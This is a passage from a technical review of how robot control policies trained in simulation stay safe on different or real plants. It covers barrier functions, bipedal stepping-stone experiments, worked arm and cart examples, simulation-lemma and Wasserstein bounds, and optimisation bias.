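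Here, a high-fidelity simulator is one that closely matches a particular robot. In an older paper, *Robust Feedback Motion Policy Design Using Reinforcement Learning*, Castillo, Weng and colleagues trained a walking policy in MuJoCo and then tested it in the robot manufacturer's own simulator, which had the same control interface, communication delay and model parameters as the robot. They ran the policy on the robot only after that test.

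| Evaluation plant | What it shares with training | What it can reveal | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed parameters | Equations, engine and software | Sensitivity to a known quantity | Chen and colleagues: a humanoid on a floor with friction 0.1, below the training range of 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Added effects, such as motor lag | Everything except the new effect | Reliance on an idealisation | Chen and colleagues: a hopping robot whose commands take effect 8 milliseconds late |
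| Changed structure | The task and most of the robot's design | Reliance on simplified joints or linkages | *Too Much of a Good Thing*: full linkages in MuJoCo, with retraining |
| Another physics engine | The robot's description and most parameters | Reliance on one engine's treatment of motion and contact | *SKooP*: Isaac Gym to MuJoCo |
| High-fidelity simulator | Whatever both simulators leave out | Problems with delays, interfaces and robot-specific parameters | *Booster Lab*: a third simulator, Webots, with the robot model and interface used for deployment |
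| Real robot | The policy and often the control software | Effects that nobody modelled | *Beyond Domain Randomization*: a two-legged robot carrying 15 kg |

A test can combine different kinds of mismatch. *Beyond Domain Randomization* added the 15 kg payload when it moved the policy from Isaac Sim to MuJoCo. That test shows whether the robot can do the job under both changes, but not how much difficulty each one causes.

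Testing a policy in a second simulator can help explain a later failure on the robot if both tests use the same software. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) uses the same observation and control code for its check in a second simulator as for the physical robot. If a policy passes the check and then fails on the robot, the cause is more likely to be a difference between the plants than a fault in that code.

### Who chooses the size and direction of the change?

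The experimenter usually chooses how much the evaluation plant differs from the training plant, and in which direction. Suppose the arm has learned to apply 9.3 newton-metres when the forearm is horizontal and turning at 0.8 radians per second, which is just enough for the 2 kg load. With a 1 kg load, the same torque slows the forearm and the test is easy to pass. With a 3 kg load, the margin h falls at 7.2 per second, but the barrier condition allows at most 1 per second. An experimenter who tried only lighter loads would wrongly conclude that the policy tolerates changes in load.

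The size of a change also depends on how the policy was trained, so the same evaluation plant can fall within one policy's training conditions and outside another's. Chen and colleagues test a humanoid with command delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. Policies using domain randomization had been trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, whereas a standard policy had been trained without randomization.

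*Robust Gymnasium* warns that the choice of disturbance parameters can significantly affect how learning algorithms compare. The problem is worse if researchers choose the range after seeing the results. Suppose they test the arm with loads up to 5 kg, find that it fails above 3 kg and report that it is safe up to 3 kg. This is a useful measurement of the policy's limit, but the policy could not have failed to meet it, because they chose the range from the loads it had already handled. The measurement becomes a test only when they compare the limit with a load the arm must carry for some independent reason. Choi and colleagues' payload ranges are measured limits of this kind.

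A test that changes one quantity at a time can miss failures caused by combinations of changes. Suppose again that the arm's motor can deliver 12 newton-metres. At the speed limit, with the forearm horizontal, a 2.4 kg load needs 11.76 newton-metres, so the arm can hold its speed. If a drained battery cuts the available torque by 15%, to 10.2 newton-metres, the arm can still hold its speed with a 2 kg load, which needs 9.8. With both the heavier load and the drained battery, the motor cannot keep the forearm within the limit, because it needs 11.76 newton-metres and has only 10.2.

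Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation, where combined changes hurt performance more than any single one. Their main set of tests compares methods on the same 220 altered conditions, changing one factor at a time, often in both directions. Gravity on the simulated walking robots, for instance, ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 times normal. A separate set combines changes in mass, friction, motor strength and delay.

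One of these combined tests simulates a one-legged hopper but takes its ranges from published work on a humanoid robot. Borrowed ranges limit the experimenter's freedom to choose convenient values, but they describe a different machine. Measurements of the robot itself are a better basis. Chen and colleagues used hardware logs from a two-armed robot with a policy learned from demonstrations to measure a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. They placed both values at the second of four test levels, so the tests included milder and more severe conditions than those on the robot.

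Some quantities, such as joint friction, are harder to read from a log. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that replays a real robot's recorded commands in a simulator and measures how much the simulated motion differs from the recorded motion. A researcher could repeat this with many friction values, keep all those that reproduce the recording about equally well, and test the policy across that range. The recordings must also cover the conditions in which the robot will work, because logs from a new robot with an empty hand don't show the range of friction in a worn robot carrying a load.

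## What did the bipedal walking tests show?

Choi and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation, on two kinds of plant based on the walking robot RABBIT. The first had twice the mass and inertia of the nominal model, as in training. The second had RABBIT's original mass, with a weight added to the torso. Both included motor lag, which was absent in training, so no test used exactly the plant that produced the training data.

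The lag is a mild change. With a time constant of 0.004 seconds, a motor delivers 63% of a commanded change in torque after 4 milliseconds and 92% after 10 milliseconds, the length of one time step in training. Because the lag is mild, the tests at doubled mass mainly test whether the network learned the right correction, while those with a torso weight test whether that correction still works on a different plant. Every test included the lag, so the results cannot show how much harm it did on its own.

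### Walking on flat ground

The flat-ground tests covered only stability. The robot had to keep to its planned gait, and the controllers had no barrier functions or friction constraint. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of correcting the nominal model. In the added-input method, the network adds a term to the torque formula so that the joints respond as the nominal model predicts. In the corrected-condition method, the network corrects the predicted rate of change of V, the robot's deviation from its gait, and the torque formula stays the same.

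Both methods kept the robot walking stably for ten steps with its mass doubled. The nominal controller failed, and so did an adaptive controller, which adjusts to model error while the robot walks instead of learning it beforehand.

The corrected-condition method also kept the ratio of horizontal to vertical force on the foot below 0.8 throughout, although nothing in the controller required it. The added-input method exceeded 0.8 in the first two steps. On a real floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the foot would have slipped and the robot could have fallen. The simulated robot kept walking, so the simulation evidently did not apply that friction limit.

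With a 32 kg load on its torso, equal to its own mass, RABBIT again walked for ten steps under both methods. It could carry up to 72 kg (225% of its mass) under the corrected-condition method and up to 53 kg (166%) under the added-input method. Choi and colleagues do not explain the difference or state how many runs each limit is based on.

### Stepping stones at doubled mass

The stepping-stone test adds the safety constraint. Each step must land within a 5 cm interval whose near edge is 30 to 40 cm from the standing foot. The planned gait has a step length of 35 cm. A robot that repeated this step exactly would land inside the interval only about half the time, so the controller has to keep adjusting the step length.

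Choi and colleagues plot a 20-step walk at doubled mass, in which the trained policy placed every foot inside the interval and kept the force ratio below 0.8. They also ran the nominal controller ten times for 20 steps each, under the same friction constraints. It broke the step-length constraint after an average of 5.6 ± 4.64 steps. If 4.64 is a standard deviation, some runs probably broke the constraint after a step or two, while others lasted ten or more.

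The trained policy completed 20 steps, which a controller that averages 5.6 would seldom do, so the learned correction very probably helped. However, the comparison is uneven because it uses ten runs of the nominal controller but only one plotted run of the trained policy, and 20 successful steps are too few to establish a low failure rate. The stone spacings followed the training distribution, so apart from the motor lag, this tested learning rather than plant mismatch.

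### The 43 to 72 kg range

Choi and colleagues then returned the robot to its original mass and loaded its torso. They report that the policy stayed within its safety and friction constraints with loads between 43 and 72 kg, or 134% to 225% of the robot's mass. This implies that lighter and heavier loads broke at least one constraint, although the researchers give no results outside that range.

A load of 32 kg brings the robot to 64 kg, exactly the total mass of the training plant, yet it lies outside the range. So do all lighter loads, down to no load at all, where the plant matches the nominal model in everything but the motor lag. Choi and colleagues offer no explanation for the lower limit, so any account of it is an inference. One likely factor is where the mass sits. Castillo, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, list RABBIT's parts as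 a 12 kg torso, two thighs of 6.8 kg and two shins of 3.2 kg. The plants then compare as follows:

| Plant | Torso and load (kg) | Each leg (kg) | Total (kg) | In the reported range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load (same masses as the nominal model) | 12 | 10 | 32 | No |
| Training plant | 24 | 20 | 64 | Not applicable |
| 32 kg load | 44 | 10 | 64 | No |
| 43 kg load | 55 | 10 | 75 | Yes, at the lower limit |
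| 72 kg load | 84 | 10 | 104 | Yes, at the upper limit |

With the 32 kg load, the plant has the same total mass as in training, but the mass is distributed differently. The torso is nearly twice as heavy, and each leg is half as heavy. A torque that suits a 20 kg leg will probably swing a 10 kg leg too far or too fast. Total mass is therefore a poor measure of how similar two plants are.

In the walking tests, too much correction is as dangerous as too little, because a step can be too long or too short. The robot arm had only an upper speed limit, which extra upward torque could never break. If the forearm also had to turn at 0.7 radians per second or faster, too much upward torque could break that lower limit. For example, at 0.8 radians per second, the policy trained with a 2 kg load applies 9.3 newton-metres, which would slow a forearm carrying a 1 kg load to 0.62 radians per second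 within 0.01 seconds. Similarly, a walking robot that corrects too much can step past the stone.

The unloaded robot's similarity to the nominal model doesn't protect it either, because the trained controller applies a learned correction to the designer's equations. That correction was learned on a robot twice as heavy, so the controller underestimates the effect of its torques on the unloaded robot by about half.

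In the failed training run at half the nominal mass, the robot lost control almost at once, which suggests how serious an error in this direction can be. The comparison is inexact, though, because the learned correction affects only part of the torque calculation.

The policy's success at loads from 43 kg upwards is harder to explain. The legs are equally light at every load, so their mass alone cannot account for the lower limit. A heavier torso needs more torque to hold it up, which may offset some of the excess from the learned correction. If so, the policy is safe within the range partly because two errors cancel. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

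The upper limit may simply be the heaviest load with which the robot can balance, since 72 kg was also the most that the corrected-condition method could handle on flat ground. Every simulation capped the motor torques at 200 newton-metres, which must limit the load at some point. However, the two tests used separately trained policies, so the matching figures may be a coincidence.

### What the ranges support

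In their discussion, Choi and colleagues are more cautious than in Remark 4 and claim only "some robustness" to additional uncertainty. The ranges support that claim, but not the unqualified statement that the policy works well on a different plant. A policy trained with one mass distribution stayed within its constraints on some plants with a very different one, even with more than twice the robot's mass on its torso. The tests do not show that the policy remains safe on every plant close to the training plant, or on every plant between the nominal model and the heaviest successful load.

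The weight on the robot's torso is meant to represent a payload. A robot that meets its constraints only when carrying at least 43 kg cannot safely walk over to collect the payload, and it becomes unsafe again when it puts the payload down. A designer who knew only the upper limit on the weight would miss this danger.

Choi and colleagues do not say how many runs or steps they simulated at each load, how far apart the tested loads were, or where on the torso the weight sat. They also do not report failure rates outside the range or which constraint failed there. A foot that lands a few millimetres beyond a stone at 40 kg would be a much smaller problem than an immediate fall.

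They also report successful checks with joint friction that reduces motor power by 15%, with joint damping, and with links that bend by up to 5% of their length. They give no step counts or constraint margins for these checks and don't make clear whether they trained a new policy for each one. If they did, the checks would concern model error, not plant mismatch.

### Stepping stones on a physical robot

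The following year, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone problem on AMBER-3M, in what they describe as the first experiment with control barrier functions for safety on a two-legged robot. AMBER-3M weighs 22 kg and, like RABBIT, has five links, four motors and point feet, and moves in a vertical plane.

The controller allows the swinging foot a wide interval of positions at the start of a step and narrows it to the width of the stone by the end. One barrier function keeps the foot behind the front edge of the interval, and another keeps it ahead of the back edge.

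After two rounds of learning the error in these barrier conditions on the robot itself, the largest violation was still 1.9 cm. To allow for the remaining error, the researchers used stones 10 cm wide but set the stone width in the controller to 8 cm.

If the stones were centred on their targets, the extra width gave the foot 1 cm of margin on each side. With a 1.9 cm violation at touchdown, the foot would then have missed the stone by 0.9 cm. The robot crossed the stones, so the largest violation probably occurred while the foot was in the air. Either way, the safe crossing depended on wider stones as well as learning.

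As an alternative, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues simulated a controller with a built-in safety margin, which always assumed the largest possible error. It met the safety constraint, but the robot bent its torso too far and struck the ground hard. They also had to choose a layout of stones that the simulated robot could cross, because the barrier functions constrain only the feet, and some sequences of step lengths would make the robot lose its balance even if it landed on every stone.

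The same robot supplied the data and ran the final test, so this experiment does not test a change of plant. Crismariu and Cosner (2026) add in *MARCH* that the learned refinements needed for hardware removed the original method's theoretical guarantees. The evidence for safety on AMBER-3M therefore comes from the measured violations, not from a proof. Cosner had also worked on the AMBER-3M study.

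A later experiment on AMBER-3M did change the plant, from simulation to the physical robot. In *Neural Gaits*, Jimenez Rodriguez, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2022) used barrier functions to define acceptable walking, including limits on the torso's angle and the height of the swinging foot. Their policy walked stably in simulation, but on the robot it stumbled forward and could not walk without falling.

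The researchers then recorded the robot's motion, learned a correction to the model and trained the policy again. The robot could now walk unaided, but it could not walk reliably at different speeds until after another round of recording and training. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues give no trial counts, and the task did not include stepping stones. Even so, the experiment shows that a policy that works well in simulation can fail on the physical robot, and that retraining with data from the robot can fix it.

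### Later work by the two groups

The Berkeley group also tested its next method only in simulation, on a pendulum and a simple model of a bicycle. In *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2020) replaced the neural network with a statistical model that gives a probabilistic bound on its error. The constraint concerned stability, not safety.

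Barrier functions have been tested over more physical steps on a four-legged robot. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes an experiment in which ANYmal took 140 steps over stepping stones without missing one. Its controller used barrier functions both to plan the motion and to calculate the motor commands. However, balancing is easier on four legs than on two, and the experiment did not involve a learned policy.

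By 2026, members of both groups were using reinforcement learning in randomized simulations to train humanoid robots to cross stepping stones. These policies do not use a barrier function to filter foot placement, so they do not test the method of Choi and colleagues, but they show that the same task is still hard when the plant changes.

Dai, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Walk the PLANC*, tested their policy in 4,096 simulated environments for each type of terrain. It succeeded in every environment with level stones, even at high difficulty, and in 97.2% of those with stones of varying height at the highest difficulty (114 failures). The policy also crossed a long mixed course in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and controlled a physical robot as it walked over real stones. Dai and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robot. Cameras in the room tracked the robot's position, and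 it used a terrain map prepared in advance, so it did not have to find the stones itself.

Crismariu and Cosner removed this help and gave the robot a depth camera on its chest. Their policy crossed a simulated row of four stones in 66.7% of 1,024 trials. On the physical robot, they repeated the attempt until one crossing succeeded, so they claim no success rate. They found the robot much less repeatable than the simulation and attribute this to the camera's delay and inaccuracy. A failure on hardware can therefore come from sensing rather than from different dynamics.

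Only one of these humanoid projects counted its successes and failures on the physical robot. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross a course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones. The stones were 25 cm wide and 60 cm apart, and the robot's foot was 21 cm long. In MuJoCo, with 2.5 kg hands to represent a payload, the policy completed the course in all ten trials forwards and all ten backwards. It completed a similar physical course in six of ten trials, succeeding in three of five without a payload and three of five with a 2 kg payload.

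Two of the four failures began with a foot near the edge of a stone, and one with a foot near the side of the stairs. In the fourth failure, the payload swung on its hook and shifted the robot's centre of mass further than the robot was trained to handle. The physical load was lighter than the simulated one, but it could move.

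## How does a change of plant make a safe policy unsafe?

The walking tests showed which changes of plant led to failure, but seldom why. For a controller that learns a correction to a nominal model, part of the reason follows from the equations. A correction that is perfect for one plant is wrong by a definite amount on another, and the barrier condition determines how far that error can push the robot out of its safe set.

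### The error in a perfect correction

Suppose training has succeeded completely, so that the network's estimates b and a equal the error terms Δ₁ and Δ₂ of the training plant. The evaluation plant has its own values of Δ₁ and Δ₂. There the controller's prediction of h' is wrong by

e = (Δ₁,eval − Δ₁,train) + (Δ₂,eval − Δ₂,train)u

The nominal model does not appear in this formula, because its prediction is the same on both plants and cancels. A large improvement over the nominal controller during training therefore gives no information about e.

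For the robot arm, Δ₁ is zero at every load. Δ₂ is −2 with the 2 kg load and −8/3 with the 3 kg load, so a filter trained at 2 kg and tested at 3 kg has an error of −(2/3)u. At a torque of 9.3 newton-metres the error is −6.2, which is the full difference between the fall of 1 per second that the filter allows and the fall of 7.2 per second found earlier. A forearm turning at 0.8 radians per second passes the speed limit within about 0.03 seconds. The error is proportional to the torque, so it is largest when the controller applies the most torque to slow the arm.

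The new plant can also take the robot to states that were missing from the training data. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem during learning, when an updated controller moves the robot into regions where the estimates are still poor. They blend each new controller with the original one and gradually increase the new controller's weight. A change of plant after training can cause the same kind of shift without this gradual transition.

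### From an error to a violation

Suppose that the error is never worse than −δ. The filter still enforces its condition on the predicted h', so the real one satisfies

h' ≥ −αh − δ

Adding the constant δ/α to h turns this back into an ordinary barrier condition, since (h + δ/α)' ≥ −α(h + δ/α). Solving it gives

h(t) ≥ (h₀ + δ/α)e^(−αt) − δ/α

where h₀ is the value at the start. The exponential term dies away, which leaves a lower limit of −δ/α. The robot may leave the safe set, but h cannot fall further below zero than δ/α.

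Suppose a trolley should stop at a line on the floor. Let h be its distance from the line in metres, let the controller set its speed directly, and let α be 2 per second, so the filter allows an approach speed of up to 2 metres per second for every metre left. If a slope in the floor makes the trolley roll towards the line 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded, δ is 0.1 metres per second and δ/α is 5 cm. Starting 1 m away and moving as fast as the filter allows, the trolley crosses the line after 1.5 seconds and settles 5 cm beyond it. There, the controller commands it to reverse at 0.1 metres per second, which cancels the effect of the slope.

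*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) derives a direct relation of this kind between learning error and the loss of a safety guarantee. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) has a similar result for barrier functions learned without a model. A learning error of ε enlarges the guaranteed set from the states where B ≤ 0 to those where B ≤ 2βε/(1 − β), where β is a constant between 0 and 1. For the second-order barriers of the walking robot, the violation is at most δ/k₀, provided that the designer's constants rule out oscillation and the robot starts far enough inside the safe set.

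A designer can make δ/α smaller by raising α, but a larger α lets the robot approach the boundary faster and brake later. With α = 10, the trolley would stop within 1 cm of the line, but 1 m away it could be moving at 10 metres per second. The designer can instead add a margin by drawing the line 5 cm early, but this works only if they know δ for the plant on which the robot will run. Prediction errors recorded on the training plant, such as those Zhou and colleagues use to compute their margin, include the model error that remains after learning but not the plant mismatch.

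The limit on the error must also hold outside the safe set. When the arm exceeds its speed limit, the filter commands more torque, and the error of −(2/3)u grows with it. If the forearm stayed horizontal, its speed would settle at 2.96 radians per second, almost three times the limit. The filter would then command 14.7 newton-metres, which a motor limited to 12 cannot deliver. The calculation of δ/α assumes that the motor can always apply the input the filter commands, which is less likely with a heavier plant.

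### A cart that brakes too late

A motor limit can turn a harmless error into a collision. For example, suppose a cart is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 1 m away. At every moment, its policy measures the speed v and the distance d to the wall and commands a deceleration of v²/(2d), the constant deceleration that would stop the cart exactly at the wall. The policy multiplies this by the mass it has learned, 2 kg, to get the force. The motor can brake with at most 7 N.

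If the cart does weigh 2 kg, the policy applies a constant 4 newtons and the cart stops at the wall after one second. If it weighs 3 kg, each command produces only two-thirds of the intended deceleration. The cart arrives at each point faster than planned, so the policy commands more force. Solving the equation of motion gives

v = 2d^(1/3) and F = 4d^(−1/3)

with d in metres. The speed still reaches zero at the wall, so a motor of unlimited strength would compensate completely for a 50% error in the mass. But the force grows without limit as d shrinks, and it reaches 7 newtons when the cart is 0.187 m from the wall and still moving at 1.14 metres per second. From there the cart needs 0.280 m to stop. It hits the wall at 0.66 metres per second, and without the wall it would have overshot by 9 cm.

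Full braking from the start would have stopped the 3 kg cart in 0.857 m, so a safe policy existed for the heavier cart. This was not true in the earlier arm example, where the motor was too weak to hold a 3 kg load at the speed limit. The cart failed because its policy held back braking force early on, and the heavier cart needed that force to stop safely.

The policy's feedback hides the mismatch until the motor reaches its limit. With 0.5 m to go, the 3 kg cart is only 12% faster than the 2 kg cart would be there, and the motor applies 5 newtons instead of 4. A test that records only collisions would show nothing unusual, but the collision is already unavoidable. Stopping the cart at the wall always takes 1.5 times the force that the policy commands, so no controller can prevent the collision once the command exceeds 4.67 newtons. That happens after 0.2 seconds, with 0.63 m left. The motor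 reaches its limit 0.3 seconds later, so an alarm triggered by the limit would sound too late to prevent the collision.

The overshoot also grows much faster than the mismatch:

| Mass of the cart | Distance left when the motor reaches its limit | Overshoot | Distance needed with full braking from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 kg | Limit never reached | None | 0.571 m |
| 2.2 kg | 0.2 cm | 0.02 cm | 0.629 m |
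| 2.5 kg | 6.1 cm | 1.5 cm | 0.714 m |
| 3.0 kg | 18.7 cm | 9.3 cm | 0.857 m |
| 3.5 kg | 27.1 cm | 20.3 cm | 1.000 m |

Any cart heavier than 2 kg overshoots in principle, but at 2.2 kg the overshoot is 0.2 mm, too small for most tests to detect. Between 2.2 and 3 kg, the excess mass grows fivefold, while the overshoot grows more than four hundredfold. An experimenter who tested the cart at 2.2 kg and assumed harm grows in proportion to the mismatch would badly underestimate the danger at 3 kg.

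### A general limit on the change in cost

Few robots have equations simple enough to solve by hand like this. When a safety constraint applies to accumulated cost, a general theorem called the simulation lemma bounds how much a change of plant can increase that cost, and using it doesn't require solving the equations. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to study exploration in reinforcement learning.

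The lemma uses a discounted cost, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where γ is slightly less than 1, so later costs count for less. If no cost exceeds c_max, the total cannot exceed c_max/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1. The lemma measures the difference between two plants by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under the two plants. If the distance is 0.001, the two plants can be paired so that they move to the same next state in 999 steps out of 1,000.

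In the form that Tangri and Calliess use, ε is the average of this distance over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation. If both plants start from the same distribution of states, the policy's expected costs on them differ by at most

c_max γε/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because it comes from two sums. At each step, the runs on the two plants diverge with probability ε, and over a whole run these probabilities add up to about ε/(1 − γ). After they diverge, one run may incur the maximum cost at every step while the other incurs none, so their costs can differ by up to c_max/(1 − γ). If the starting distributions also differ, by a total variation distance of ε₀, the limit rises by c_max ε₀/(1 − γ).

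The formula overestimates large mismatches because it lets the plants part again after they have already parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two distributions still overlap and obtain the smallest limit that is valid for every pair of plants. Their version requires the total variation distance to stay within ε in every state, not just on average. For γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the two versions give these limits:

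| Total variation distance per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 99 | 100 |

Even the sharper limits are very loose for a safety claim. Suppose the cost must stay below 10 and the plants differ by 0.001 per step. The simulation lemma guarantees this only if the policy's cost on the training plant is at most 0.1. With a difference of 0.01, neither version gives any guarantee, even for a policy with zero cost in training.

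Lobel and Parr construct two plants that reach their limit, which proves that it cannot be improved. A safety example of their construction could be a robot that never falls on its training plant but has a 1% chance of falling at each step on the evaluation plant. If it cannot get up and every later step costs 1, its expected cost is 49.7. A robot that recovers from most stumbles would have a far lower expected cost, but the total variation distance does not distinguish between the two. A better guarantee needs more information about the plant, such as how quickly it recovers.

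ε also depends on the policy, because it is an average over the states that the policy visits. Two policies trained in the same simulator can have very different values of ε if only one stays in states that the simulator reproduces well. Measuring ε requires data from the evaluation plant in the states that the policy visits.

### Measuring how far apart the outcomes are

Total variation distance does not show how much two deterministic plants differ. In a deterministic plant, each state and input lead to exactly one next state, and if the two plants' next states differ at all, the distance is 1, its maximum. For example, with the forearm horizontal and a torque of 9.8 newton-metres, adding one gram to the arm's 2 kg load changes its speed after 0.01 seconds by about 0.0001 radians per second. The distance is still 1, and the simulation lemma gives a limit of 9,900 on a cost that cannot exceed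 100. This case is common because physics engines are usually deterministic apart from any noise that researchers add.

The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by measuring how far apart the outcomes are, not just whether they coincide. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic plants, it is the distance between the next states, which is about 0.0001 for the extra gram.

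As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use this distance to limit the cost on a real robot. For a single simulated plant, their result is

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL_C D/(1 − γ)

where D is the average Wasserstein distance between the two plants, again over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation. With several simulated plants, the formula averages over them. L_C is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the expected future cost can change as the robot's state changes. If two states are a distance x apart, their expected future costs on the real plant differ by at most L_C x.

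The assumption that such a constant exists excludes some natural costs. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the arm's speed limit has no such constant, because two speeds on either side of the limit have costs that differ by 1 however close the speeds are. A cost that rises linearly from 0 at 0.9 radians per second to 1 at 1.0 satisfies the assumption, with a slope of 10.

Even then, L_C depends on whether small differences persist, shrink or grow over time. If a difference in speed persists unchanged, L_C can be as large as 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000, and one extra gram raises the cost by at most 9.9. If feedback shrinks the difference by a tenth at every step, L_C is about 92 and the cost rises by at most 0.9. If differences grow by more than about 1% per step, the calculation gives no finite value. This can happen with a balancing robot whenever its feedback is too weak to correct a disturbance.

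L_C describes the real plant under the finished policy, so a designer cannot get it from a simulator. As and colleagues acknowledge that estimating either L_C or D requires data from the real system, and their training method, SPiDR, instead uses a quantity that can be calculated in simulation. The Wasserstein limit therefore shows that a plant is dangerous if it differs a lot from the simulator or amplifies small differences, but it rarely gives designers a number they can use directly.

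As and colleagues also show that a small distance does not by itself make a policy safe. In their example, a robot chooses once between two actions. Each action leads either to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step or to a state that brings neither. For one choice of their parameters, the probabilities of reaching the costly state are as follows:

| Action | Every simulated plant | Real plant |
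|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With γ = 0.99, let the cost limit be 50.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.51. In simulation, A earns more reward than B and meets the limit exactly, so training selects A. On the real plant, A's cost is 51.48, which exceeds the limit, while B would have met it. Averaging over more simulated plants does not help, because they all have the same error.

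The violation in this example is only 2%, but As and colleagues prove that a violation can occur however close the simulated plants are to the real one. The policy is vulnerable because it uses its whole cost allowance, which leaves no margin for an unfavourable change of plant. Reward often encourages this, since a robot that moves faster or passes closer to an obstacle usually finishes its task sooner.

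### When the simulator leaves out part of the robot

When a constraint forbids any departure from the safe set, a single departure does more harm than small differences in accumulated cost. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies this stricter constraint for a mismatch that designers introduce on purpose. They train the policy on a reduced-order model, which leaves out some of the robot's states to make learning easier, and then run it on the full-order plant.

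Rabiei and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to tilt to accelerate sideways. The reduced-order model contains only its position and velocity, and treats the tilt as an input that takes effect at once. On the full-order plant, a separate controller has to turn the body to the commanded angle, which takes time. The tilt affects the position and velocity, but they do not affect how the tilt changes. Rabiei and colleagues call this one-way structure a cascade. The motor lag in Choi and colleagues' evaluations has the same structure, with the delivered torque in place of the tilt.

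Rabiei and colleagues assume that a fraction r of the average tilt error survives each step and that every change in the command adds new error, at most s times the size of the change. Let e₀ be the initial error, D the total expected change in the command over the whole flight, and p the probability of failure allowed in training. The probability that the full-order quadrotor stays in its safe set throughout is then at least

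1 − p − L(e₀ + sD)/(1 − r)

The proof assumes that the total variation distance between the next outer states of the two plants is at most L times the average tilt error. The probability of any event over a whole flight, including the event that the quadrotor never leaves the safe set, can then differ between the plants by at most the sum of these distances. The factor 1/(1 − r) appears because each error carries over into the following steps, shrinking as it does.

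A designer can reduce the loss from transfer with a better tilt controller, which lowers r and s, or train for a stricter p, so that the failures allowed in training and the loss from transfer together stay within the intended limit. The loss also depends on the policy, through the term D. A policy that makes frequent, abrupt changes to its command loses more of its guarantee than one that tilts smoothly.

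For realistic numbers, however, the guaranteed probability falls quickly. Suppose gusts change the quadrotor's horizontal speed at each 0.05-second step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. Near hover, L is then about 2 per radian. If r and s are both 0.5 and the initial error is zero, the loss of guaranteed probability is 2D. Tilting 15 degrees and back adds up to slightly more than half a radian, which is enough to reduce the guaranteed probability to zero.

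In the experiment, the policy had to fly the quadrotor to a goal at a horizontal position of 9 m without going beyond 9 m. The goal was on the edge of the safe set, so any overshoot was a violation, as with the cart and the wall. Rabiei and colleagues varied the natural frequency of the tilt controller, which sets how fast it responds, from 2 to 12 radians per second. They also varied its damping ratio, which sets how strongly it suppresses oscillation, from 0.2 to 1.0. They ran each pair of settings from 100 starting conditions.

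Violations occurred only when the tilt controller's natural frequency was 5 radians per second or less and its damping ratio was 0.6 or less. The average tilt error was also highest in that region. The trained policy was the same in every run, so whether it was safe depended only on the tilt controller.

The experiment supports the link between tracking and safety, but it does not test the formula's numbers. The simulated quadrotor's equations contain no random noise, so the total variation distance is 1 for almost any tilt error, and no finite L exists. Rabiei and colleagues argue that the assumption about L generally holds in practice because noise spreads out the possible next states. That is plausible for a quadrotor in gusty air, but calmer air makes L larger and the guarantee weaker.

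### Why training exploits the simulator's errors

The limits above hold for any policy, even one chosen without using the simulator. But reinforcement learning chooses a policy because it does well in the simulator, and some policies do well there only because the simulator is wrong about them. The chosen policy's simulated cost is therefore lower, on average, than its true cost. This is called optimisation bias, and it occurs even if the simulator overestimates cost as often as it underestimates it.

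Suppose ten policies each have a true cost of 5, above the limit of 4.5. The simulator's estimate for each policy is 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. A developer who picks the policy with the lowest simulated cost will see a cost of 4 unless all ten estimates are too high, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The developer therefore almost always picks an unsafe policy that appears safe, even though the simulator's errors average out to zero. Reinforcement learning in effect compares far more than ten policies, so it has many more chances to find one whose cost is underestimated.

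Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) gave this effect a mathematical treatment for robots in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a policy trained on n simulated plants with randomly drawn parameters. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average reward over those n plants of a policy with parameters θ, and J(θ) its expected reward over all plants that could have been drawn. They define the simulation optimisation bias as

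E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where each maximum is over all policies. It is never negative, because the best policy for a particular sample can take advantage of that sample's peculiarities. For a cost, the signs are reversed and the simulated minimum is too low.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who may be on Mars or Venus and sets the spring to fly as low as possible. When they optimised the spring for 30 randomly drawn planets, the bias was 0.91 m of height. The bias shrinks with more draws because the sample better resembles the full distribution.

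The proof covers errors from drawing a limited number of plants, but not errors that the simulator repeats in every draw. If every simulated robot has rigid legs, drawing more of them brings the result closer to the true average for rigid robots, which may still be far from the cost on a real robot whose legs bend.

Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single nominal model solved both tasks in simulation. On the machines, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Optimisation bias could explain these failures, but a policy chosen in some other way might also have failed under the same mismatch.

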